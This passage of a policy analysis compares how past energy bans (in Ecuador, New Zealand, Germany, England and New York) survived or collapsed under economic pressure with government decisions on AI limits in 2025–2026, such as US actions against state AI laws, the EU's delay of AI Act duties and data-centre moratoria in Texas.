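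Leaving the oil in the ground would have avoided an estimated 400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so Correa was asking for $9 a tonne, only somewhat more than an EU carbon permit cost that year. The deal was hard to fund because every country would benefit whether or not it paid. Suppose 20 rich countries would each gain $300 million from the avoided warming. If they split the $3.6 billion equally, each would pay $180 million and come out $120 million ahead. But a country that paid nothing while the others paid would gain the full $300 million. Donors also had to trust that no later president would drill.

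An international pause on AI could run into the same problem. Taiwan and South Korea would lose chip exports and might ask for compensation, and each country that wanted the pause would prefer that others pay. If the pause began before the money arrived, a shortfall would give both governments a reason to leave that they could defend publicly.

### New Zealand's repeal

In 2018 Jacinda Ardern's government banned new oil and gas exploration permits everywhere except onshore Taranaki, the region where New Zealand's oil and gas industry is based. Companies kept their existing permits, so the ban did not stop any existing production. Its cost was hard to estimate because the oil and gas it affected had not yet been discovered.

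Gas then ran short. Hulbert and Seo, in *Interactive*, attribute the drop in exploration to the 2014 oil price crash and the pandemic as well as the 2018 law. A new offshore field often takes about ten years to go from exploration to production, so new permits in 2018 could hardly have led to much gas by 2025. But opponents of the ban could point to the shortage as evidence of harm, whether or not the ban had caused it.

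On 31 July 2025, New Zealand's parliament voted 68 to 54 to repeal the previous government's ban on new offshore oil and gas exploration, and the government set aside NZ$200 million to attract drillers, according to EHN's *New Zealand greenlights new offshore oil and gas search despite climate pledges*.

The repeal followed a change of government in 2023, when the National Party, which had opposed the ban, took office with two partners. One of them, New Zealand First, had been in Ardern's coalition, and its minister Shane Jones was behind the repeal (RNZ's *Petroleum law passes, with a last minute twist* (2025)). Jones had said in 2018 that he backed the prime minister "100%" on the ban, according to a newspaper column quoted by the conservative blogger Farrar (2026) in *NZ First and the oil and gas ban*.

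The ban continued to attract blame after its repeal. When Methanex, the country's largest gas user, announced that it would close its Taranaki plants in 2027, Farrar (2026), in *Thanks Labour*, held the ban responsible for 150 lost jobs and said the Iran crisis had shown the danger of relying on imported energy. The government had awarded its first new offshore permit only that July, as reported by Schuler (2026), in *New Zealand Awards First New Offshore Oil and Gas Exploration Permit*. The ban is unlikely to return soon, since the November 2026 election left the parties of the left with no path to government, according to MacManus (2026), in *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*

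### Germany's last three reactors

Germany's nuclear exit closed plants that were already earning money. A centre-left government agreed on the exit with energy companies in 2001, but Angela Merkel's government extended the plants' lives in 2010. In 2011, less than a year after the extension, the Fukushima disaster in Japan led Merkel to reverse course, and parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022, according to DW.

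By 2022 Germany had three reactors left, which supplied about 6% of its electricity. A year's output was worth more than €3 billion at €100 a megawatt-hour, roughly the wholesale price in spring 2023. Russia had cut its gas deliveries, and energy prices had soared. The Free Democrats, a pro-business party in the governing coalition, wanted to run all three reactors until 2024. The Greens would agree only to keep two in reserve until April 2023, with no new fuel (World Nuclear News' *German cabinet approves extended reactor operations*).

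Chancellor Olaf Scholz settled the dispute by using his authority to set government policy. According to OSW's *Germany* (2022), parliament voted on 11 November to let all three reactors run until 15 April 2023 but ruled out new fuel. The economy ministry, BMWK (2022), expected their output to decline as the existing fuel ran down. The reactors closed on schedule, although the Free Democrats, the opposition and many citizens objected (Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's nuclear power era ends as remaining reactors go offline as planned*).

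The fuel rule made another extension harder, because operators would have had to order new fuel and wait for it. A government that had to relax an AI limit in an emergency could try something similar, such as letting companies use their existing chips for a few more months but forbidding them to install new ones.

### Fracking in England and New York

Fracking means pumping fluid underground at high pressure to crack rock and release oil or gas. The British government imposed a moratorium on it in England in 2019 because of earthquakes. On 22 September 2022, Liz Truss's new government lifted the moratorium, citing energy security after Russia's gas cuts (DW's *UK lifts fracking ban in England* (2022)). Truss resigned the following month, after turmoil in financial markets and a chaotic vote on fracking in Parliament. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, signalled on his second day in office that he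 would stand by the party's 2019 manifesto, which opposed fracking unless science showed it was safe (Drill or Drop?'s *Campaigners welcome U-turn on fracking moratorium* (2022)). The government restored the moratorium by ministerial statement the next day, five weeks after lifting it.

There is no good independent estimate of what England gave up by restoring its moratorium on fracking. The shale gas company Cuadrilla, which had an obvious interest in a high figure, said in *UK Government Reimposes Moratorium on Hydraulic Fracturing in England* (2022) that the industry could create tens of thousands of jobs. The moratorium had been lifted for only five weeks, too short a time for anyone to get a well going, so restoring it ended hopes of new jobs rather than existing jobs.

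Britain has since moved towards a stricter ban during an oil shock. A bill introduced on 4 November 2026 would permanently ban fracking (Holder, *Energy Independence Bill*, 2026). It would also end new licences to explore for oil and gas, but had not become law by 24 November (Full Fact, *Is the government on track to pass an Energy Independence Act?*, 2026). Ministers went ahead despite complaints that the licensing ban would cost billions of pounds in tax revenue (City AM, *King's Speech*). In New Zealand, critics of drilling bans saw the same crisis as a reason to oppose them.

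The English moratorium applies only to fracking that uses more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid per stage or 10,000 in total, according to Drill or Drop?'s *Ban must "shut the door" on all forms of fracking* (2026). Hayhurst reported in *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* (2026) that the government refused in September to ban smaller operations. If limits on AI also applied only above a threshold, developers could plan their training runs to stay just below it.

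New York placed a moratorium on high-volume fracking in 2008 and kept it through the Great Recession. In December 2014, a month after winning re-election, Governor Andrew Cuomo announced a ban because of health risks (Scientific American's *Fracking Banned in New York*). The state's review also found that the economic benefits would be limited (quoted in NRDC's *New York State's Fracking Ban Is Official*). New Yorkers could see some of what they were giving up in neighbouring Pennsylvania, which allowed fracking and collected about $200 million a year in fees from its gas wells, an amount well under 1% of New York's budget.

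New York's fracking ban began as a regulatory decision, which a later governor could have tried to undo. State senator Metzger (2019) introduced a bill to give it "the permanence of law". Legislators wrote the ban into a budget that Cuomo signed on 3 April 2020 (*Hydrofracking Ban Codified in New York*), as the pandemic was pushing the economy into recession. Natural gas was very cheap that spring, so drillers had little to gain from fighting for access.

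### The wells Ecuador voted to close

Ecuador started pumping oil from the Yasuní block in 2016. On 20 August 2023, almost 60% of voters chose to stop in a referendum (ABC News' *Ecuador's citizens voted to stop oil drilling in heart of Amazon*). The block was producing about 57,000 barrels a day (Mongabay's *Ecuador government weighs delaying closure of controversial ITT oil block* (2024)). Petroecuador, the state oil company, expected the block to bring in about $14 billion over 20 years, the journalist Radwin reported. That averages $700 million a year, roughly 0.6% of Ecuador's GDP.

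The Constitutional Court had ruled that a vote to stop drilling would oblige the government to shut every well by 31 August 2024. But the outgoing president intended to continue oil production, and neither candidate to replace him seemed keen to end it (*Struggle over Yasuni/ITT will continue in Ecuador* (2023)). The government closed the first well three days before the deadline, under a plan that would take at least five years, according to Cuenca High Life's *First Yasuní oil well shuts down* (2024).

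Petroecuador said it had closed ten wells in 2024, reducing output by 10,000 barrels a day, and planned to abandon 48 more in 2025, AméricaEconomía reported. The government counted five closures in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador officials ignore rainforest protection referendum* (2025). In May 2026, Juan Bay, president of the Indigenous Waorani Nation, said that only ten of the 247 wells had closed, according to Mongabay's *Ecuador failing to end Yasuni oil drilling* (2026).

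In 2013 the Yasuní oil was only a possible source of income. Ten years later it was paying for public services, and ministers who obeyed the voters would have had to replace that money. Closing the wells also required the state oil company to dismantle its own business, whereas an official can enforce a ban on new drilling by refusing permits. Likewise, a government could enforce a ban on new data centres more easily than an order to switch off existing ones.

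### Four features compared

| Ban | Outcome | Was the gain already being earned? | Was the cost visible? | Did a change of government come first? | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US offshore drilling | Ended in 2008 | No | Yes, petrol prices | No | Presidential order and annual budget clause |
| Ecuador's 2007 plan | Ended in 2013 | No | Partly, missing donations | No | President's initiative |
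| New Zealand exploration | Repealed in 2025 | No | Yes, gas shortage and lost jobs | Yes | Law |
| German nuclear exit | Held, three and a half months late | Yes | Yes, electricity prices | Yes, in 2021, but the Greens joined the new coalition | Law |
| English fracking | Lifted and restored in 2022 | No | Yes, gas prices | New prime minister each time, same party | Ministerial statement |
| New York fracking | Held | No | Partly, Pennsylvania's income | No change of party | Regulation, then law from 2020 |
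| Ecuador's 2023 vote | Stands, mostly not carried out | Yes | Yes, exports and public revenue | Yes | Referendum and court ruling |

All three bans that ended covered oil or gas that nobody was selling yet. If people mind losses more than missed gains, those bans should have been the easiest to keep. A partial explanation may be that governments rarely ban a profitable activity already under way unless support for the ban is unusually strong, as it was in Germany after Fukushima. Ecuador's second ban fits the idea that losses matter more, since the government was reluctant to give up income it already had.

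Some bans fell when prices were high but others held, so a visible cost alone was not enough to end one. Public attitudes to the banned activity probably mattered more. In 2008 most Americans told pollsters they favoured more offshore drilling, whereas fracking is one of Britain's least popular energy sources, according to ECIU's *Energy issues in King's Speech*. Limits on data centres, which many American voters dislike, may therefore be more likely to survive a downturn than limits on a service people enjoy using.

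New Zealand repealed its ban after a change of government, but Bush and Correa had each been in office for years when they acted. A ban's legal form mainly affected how quickly it could end. Truss lifted the fracking moratorium 16 days after taking office, while New Zealand's coalition took about 20 months to repeal a law it had opposed from the start. American recessions since 1945 have lasted less than a year on average, so a recession might end before lawmakers could repeal an AI limit written into permanent law, though a determined majority could act faster.

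An energy shortage raises oil and gas prices, so ending a drilling ban looks like a remedy even when new wells would take a decade. A recession usually lowers those prices. Oil fell from about $145 a barrel in July 2008 to below $40 that December, and offshore drilling came to seem less urgent.

Computing power would likewise become cheaper in an AI bust, but more expensive if demand kept growing under a ban on new data centres. A training pause would not raise prices in the same way, because customers would not already be paying for the models it prevented.

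## What governments did about AI limits in 2025 and 2026

No government has had to decide whether to keep a costly AI limit through a recession. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled, and inflation was still above the Federal Reserve's target. Decisions from 2025 and 2026 can therefore help show whether dependence on AI makes limits politically damaging, but not whether a recession would end them.

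Even the first test is difficult, because different motives can lead to the same decision. A president who worries about growth, one who worries about China and one who wants to please technology companies would all oppose a strict AI law. Official statements help a little, though politicians choose the reasons they expect to sound best. The limits a government fought are often better evidence. If it mainly feared for growth, it would fight hardest against limits that stop construction or lower share prices, and would tolerate those that cost companies little, such as incident reporting.

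### Trump's order against state AI laws

On 18 November 2025, President Trump wrote on his social network that AI investment was helping to make the American economy the "HOTTEST" in the world, but that overregulation by the states threatened this "Growth Engine". He urged Congress to pass one federal standard, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes him at greater length. He also accused some states of trying to build left-wing ideology into AI models, and warned that without one standard China would "easily catch us in the AI race".

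On 11 December, with no federal standard in place, Trump signed an executive order that gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify burdensome state laws, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.

The order emphasizes growth much less than the November post does. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), begins with the race against foreign adversaries. Trump then objects to state laws because 50 sets of rules are hard to comply with, some laws make companies embed "ideological bias" in their models, and some regulate business beyond the state's borders. He mentions the economy only in passing, in references to economic security and trillions of dollars of investment.

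This is weak evidence that growth didn't matter to him. The federal government can ask a court to strike down a state law for interfering with interstate commerce, but not for slowing the economy, so his lawyers had good reason to stress objections other than slower growth.

Trump asked his advisers, including David Sacks, to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave most state rules on data centres in place. If his main aim had been to protect economic growth, he would have started with the data centre rules, because they can stop construction. By comparison, if 100 companies each spent $10 million a year complying with state rules on testing and disclosure, the total would be $1 billion, or about 0.003% of GDP.

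There are other explanations for the exemption. Land use is traditionally a local matter, and a bill that overrode the states on it might have lost votes in Congress. The exemption also applied only to the proposed law, so the task force could still sue over data-centre rules. Still, Trump was willing to leave the most expensive state limits in place while he attacked others that cost much less.

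The dispute was also about federal power. Several prominent Republican governors wanted states to keep the right to regulate AI, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Backs Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025). These governors also had economies to look after, so their quarrel with the president was not simply about whether to support growth. On 8 December, Trump demanded "only One Rulebook" and complained that 50 states, "many of them bad actors", would be involved in approving AI, as quoted in LexisNexis' *Will Trump's Executive Order Stifle State Efforts to Regulate AI?* (2025). He wanted the rulebook to be "minimally burdensome", although a single rulebook could in principle be strict.

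### Europe's delay

The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including some in hiring, education, credit decisions and policing. Companies that supply AI for these uses will have to manage its risks and show that it meets the law's requirements. Most of these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package of changes to digital laws called the digital omnibus.

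The European Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone AI systems, a delay of 16 months. For AI built into products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

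In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), EU legislators gave practical reasons for changing the date. The technical standards that explain how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The legislators wrote that keeping the old date risked "a significant increase in implementation costs". This is plausible, since a company that designed its tests before the standards existed might have had to redo them, but governments were also partly excusing their own lateness.

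In the Council of the EU press release *Artificial Intelligence*, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs called the law a step towards a more competitive Europe and promised conditions for "innovation and growth". The European Commission had also begun its proposal with competitiveness and lighter regulation.

Lobbying and foreign pressure could also explain the delay. Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027* (2025) reports that the EU had already weakened some environmental laws after objections from business and the American government, and that its technology rules faced similar opposition. A Commission official insisted that "simplification is not deregulation". DIGITALEUROPE, an industry lobby group, says in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that it has led calls to simplify the AI Act since early 2025, though lobby groups have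 reason to exaggerate their influence.

The delay was also part of a much wider effort by European leaders to lighten rules across the economy. Since February 2025 the Commission had proposed ten omnibus packages, covering subjects including farming, chemicals and cars.

The hope of new growth seems to have been enough to persuade Europe's leaders to choose the delay. Fear of losing an AI boom explains the decision poorly, because Europe's boom has been much smaller than that of the United States. It probably helped that the delay took no existing protection away from anyone.

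The EU relaxed only some of its AI rules. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the law as a broad pause in regulation. Legislators used the same law to ban AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, after a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company. They also did not postpone the separate duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The delay mostly concerns how companies use AI, so it is a poor guide to whether Europe would keep a limit on training. The new date may also change, since governments can postpone a rule more than once, as Australia did with its emissions trading scheme.

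### Trump's refusal of a slowdown

On 13 September 2026, Trump rejected the industry leaders' call for slower AI development, a day after Dario Amodei published it. He told reporters that "We're leading China in AI" and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He said the government could put guardrails in place, but that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium that day, predicting that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". Neither man mentioned growth, jobs or share prices in the remarks quoted in MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

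The next morning Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He said his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and had used it to stop Amodei from doing bad things (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*). So he accepted some government control of AI, and seems to have objected mainly to control he had not chosen himself.

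Trump sees AI as supercharging the American economy, but he framed the choice about slowing it as a matter of beating China, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). He came closest to an economic argument when he asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

Growth and rivalry with China are hard to separate as motives, because a country that leads in AI would expect to profit from it. But they lead to different responses to an international slowdown. A president who feared only China could agree to slow down if inspectors could confirm that China had done so too, while one who feared for growth would still refuse, because American companies would spend less on data centres whatever China did. Amodei had asked for negotiations with China as well as for safety standards among democracies. In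 his reported remarks that weekend, Trump did not offer to slow down if China did. He may have cared about more than the race, or he may have thought that no such agreement would hold.

Lobbying is a less convincing explanation than usual, because some of the industry's most powerful companies were asking for the opposite of what Trump did. OpenAI and Musk had backed Amodei, and in a July letter 1,134 employees of AI companies had urged the government to develop ways to control how fast AI advances (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). But Nvidia sided with Trump. Garekar reports that on 14 September Trump telephoned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, live on stage at a conference and called the fears about AI "a hoax". This fits the fall in Nvidia's shares that day.

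### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Three months earlier, on 12 June 2026, the same government had ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two leading AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company said it had to disable the models for all customers to comply, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

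Officials cited national security. Garekar reports that they feared people could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards and used export law because the United States had no law on AI safety. In the same month, Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether to submit new models for government review. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after examining the security concerns.

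Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) notes that the controls came after the label and that the government never explained them to the company. If the dispute was the real reason for the controls, they are evidence of how the government treats a company it distrusts rather than how it weighs growth against safety.

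Whatever its motive, the government took away products that people were already using. Theories of loss aversion suggest that withdrawing a product should be harder than preventing a future model. But the withdrawal was brief and affected only Anthropic, whose customers could switch to its older models or to rivals' models. No construction site closed, and other companies probably gained some of the sales Anthropic lost. An administration that feared for growth could therefore order the withdrawal without contradicting itself. A rule that removed every company's best models at once would have been a much harder test of whether the administration would limit AI despite the harm to growth.

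### Data-centre limits in Texas and elsewhere

State and local governments have imposed costlier limits. In *The Data Center Pause We Need*, Bernstein and Bloom (2026) report that local moratoria on data centres were spreading from New York to Virginia, Georgia and Texas by September 2026, and that over two-thirds of people nationally opposed new data centres in their own communities. They also cite reports that construction unions were threatening to withhold support from candidates who opposed the projects. The unions' threats are a political cost of the kind Sacks predicted, but they came from people whose jobs were at stake, not from voters as a whole.

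Texas has a large amount of data centre construction planned. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, called the state "the epicenter of AI development" when the head of Google visited in November 2025. By August 2026, he had ordered a pause in some data centre approvals. About 300 large data centres faced possible delays, though many other projects fell outside the order, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

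Abbott went further in September, when he told the state's environmental regulator to issue no permits to data-centre projects until they had completed audits of their effects on the grid and water supply. "Simply put, Texans must come first," he said. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had been calling since July for a moratorium on approvals until the legislature passed new protections. According to *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans* (Bickerton, 2026), she wanted developers to prove that households would not pay more for electricity or water, to hire unionised workers and to give up secrecy agreements. She also wanted to end their subsidies.

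So both candidates for governor of Texas, one of the states with the most AI investment to lose, proposed to restrict it. Public opinion is the obvious reason. In an August poll of registered voters in Texas, 57% opposed a data centre in their community and 30% supported one. Abbott issued his September order even though SpaceX had agreed a month earlier to spend $16.8 billion on a chip factory in the state. Musk spent at least $224 million in Texas on Republican candidates, but Hinojosa still won the governorship.

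Texas may have found it easier to risk losing AI investment than a whole country would. It has no personal income tax, so it collects much less than California does from rising share prices. The state would also bear only part of the cost of a moratorium, while Texan households would notice higher electricity bills directly.

Hinojosa's demand for union labour could also divide opponents of a moratorium. Builders who dislike a moratorium might support the conditions for ending it if these guaranteed them better jobs later. Bernstein and Bloom similarly recommend a pause during which developers, unions and host communities negotiate lasting agreements.

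None of these conditions concerns the danger of the AI itself. If developers paid for their own power plants and found enough water, the reasons for the moratorium would largely disappear, even if the models trained in the data centres had become more dangerous. People who support limits on data centres may therefore not support limits on training.

Hinojosa's moratorium is also still a promise, since she doesn't take office until January. If the legislature refused to pass her protections, a temporary pause could last for years. She would then have to decide whether to keep it as builders finished their existing projects and ran out of work, which would test her commitment far better than a campaign pledge did.

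### What Hassett conceded in November

In the elections of 3 November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters tightened the rules on data centres almost everywhere they voted on them. The election website Ballotpedia counted about 50 local measures on data centres in 2026, and majorities favoured stricter limits in at least 46. In a CNBC poll, 56% of midterm voters called data centres a crucial or major issue, and 62% of those who called it crucial preferred a Democrat for Congress. Both poll figures appear in EconoTimes' *Hassett Says Trump Respects Communities Opposing Data Center Projects* (2026).

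Bickerton also cites a Newsweek analysis which found that members of Congress who supported data centres were more likely to lose their seats than those who opposed them. This does not prove that data centres were the reason. If more of the supporters were Republicans, many would have lost anyway in a good year for Democrats. But politicians may well believe that data centres were to blame, and that belief is enough to change how they vote.

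AI shares crashed two days after the election. On Friday 6 November, as the market began to recover, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told reporters that the economy could flourish even if data-centre construction slowed. He said growth did not depend on completing every planned data centre, and that GDP could grow by about 4% without an outside shock, according to 信報. He added that the president respected communities that did not want data centres.

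This was a change of tone for Hassett, who had told Fox News in July that towns with data centres thrive, according to Raw Story's *Instant backlash as Trump aide insists 'sleepy towns' will love noisy AI* (2026). It also conflicted with the message from Trump, who had blamed the market crash on the Democrats' victory the day before. If restrictions on data centres were enough to crash the market, it is hard to see how the economy could flourish with fewer data centres.

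In CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*, Wall Street analysts warn that the political backlash could reduce AI investment and slow growth. Capital Economics expects the hyperscalers to increase their spending from about $800 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2027.

Hassett and the analysts could both be right. Furman's simulation suggests that the end of the boom, including the gains in AI shares, would cut growth by about half a percentage point in the first year. Subtracting that from Hassett's 4% leaves 3.5%, which most governments would welcome. A halt in Texas alone would have a much smaller effect. The state has about a quarter of the country's planned AI building, and the whole buildout has raised American GDP by about 0.3%. Stopping Texas's quarter would lower GDP by less than 0.1% even if none of it moved elsewhere, and in practice some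 would.

Hassett's statement is therefore strong evidence against the claim that no government can accept any limit on AI. He had good reason to defend data centres, since he worked for the industry's most powerful supporter. Yet he told voters that the economy would manage without some of them, instead of warning that restrictions would ruin it.

However, he was talking about slower construction where local people did not want it, not a national halt or a pause in training. He expected that local votes would not change existing timetables, and that later projects would tend to go to states with more welcoming governors. He also had investors to calm, so he was unlikely to tell them that the economy depended on the companies whose shares had just crashed.

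The adviser's growth forecast also assumed no outside shock. If a shock had already pushed growth down to −1%, losing another half point would make a recession noticeably worse, and he might then call the same restrictions unaffordable. His concession therefore doesn't show what a government would do in a recession.

The administration had spent a year promoting data centres for the growth they brought. By November 2026 growth was strong, but many voters disliked data centres, and the president's party had lost Congress. This suggests that voters can punish politicians for opposing limits as well as for imposing them. Respecting local refusals may have done the administration less political damage, even if it meant slightly less investment.

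### Andreessen's warning to the Fed

Ten days after Hassett's remarks, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen warned at a San Francisco Federal Reserve conference that regulation could keep AI from doing much for growth (Brown, 2026, *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI*). Andreessen co-leads a task force on jobs and productivity for the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh.

Andreessen divided the economy into fast-changing industries, such as technology and media, and slow-changing ones, such as health care, education and housing. He said the slow ones "are not legally allowed to have rapid change", referring to limits on those industries rather than on AI companies. As a result, he said, AI might have little effect on some of Americans' largest expenses, and "we may just continue to stagnate". He thought this would disappoint both people who expected AI to transform the economy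 and people who expected it to destroy jobs.

If he is right, limits on AI development would cost less than the industry's more optimistic forecasts imply. Suppose a new generation of models could raise productivity across the economy by 0.8%, but existing rules kept industries that make up half the economy from using the models. The gain would be only 0.4%, and delaying the models by a year would cost about $130 billion instead of $260 billion. A government could also combine the two policies by relaxing rules on building homes or training nurses to raise growth, and slowing the training of new models to reduce the danger.

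Andreessen may also be too pessimistic. Erik Wexler, who runs a large non-profit health system, told the conference that AI tools for transcribing appointments were saving some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. Hospitals had adopted those tools under existing rules. Andreessen invests in technology companies, so he has a financial interest in looser regulation. The Fed cannot change the rules on health care or AI, though it can use his view of growth in its forecasts.

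### Separating growth from other motives

The table shows how much growth each decision put at stake. The last column is a rough judgement, because nobody has published an estimate for most of these decisions.

| Decision | Reason given | Other likely motives | Growth at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Foreign rivals, conflicting rules, ideological bias | Growth, federal power | Little, since it left most data-centre rules alone |
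| US withdrawal of two Anthropic models, June 2026 | National security | Dispute with Anthropic | Very little |
| EU delay of high-risk duties, July 2026 | Late standards, competitiveness | Lobbying, American pressure, wider deregulation | Little |
| Trump's refusal of a slowdown, September 2026 | China | Growth, presidential control | Possibly a lot, mainly through share prices |
| Texas permit halt, September 2026 | Electricity, water | Governor's election | Some, if projects did not move elsewhere |

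Fear for growth explains some of these decisions better than others. If it had been the only motive, governments would have resisted the limits that put the most growth at stake and accepted the rest. Trump's refusal of a slowdown fits that pattern, as does the brief withdrawal of Anthropic's models. But Trump and the EU also acted against rules that cost little, and Texas halted permits for projects worth billions of dollars.

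Which party governs does not explain the differences either. Abbott and Trump are both Republicans who had praised AI investment. But Abbott had to answer to people who lived near the data centres and could find them a burden, while Trump was thinking about how the projects could help the United States compete with China.

This comparison includes only decisions that governments made, so it probably understates the influence of the economy. Officials may never propose a limit they think would be ruinous, as Block's and Lindblom's theories predict. For example, a count of published orders and votes would leave out any training pause that an adviser had talked a minister out of.

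Drafts and internal advice would be better evidence of governments' motives than speeches are. If officials removed a training limit from a bill after the Treasury estimated its effect on GDP or share prices, the economic motive would be fairly clear. If they removed it after a briefing on Chinese models, rivalry with China would be the better explanation. Governments rarely publish such documents while the decision still matters.

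The new Congress may provide some evidence sooner. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house. Democrats could therefore vote for a strict national limit without expecting it to take effect. A bill they expected to become law would be better evidence, especially if it exempted data centres already under construction or delayed the most expensive rules until after the 2028 election.
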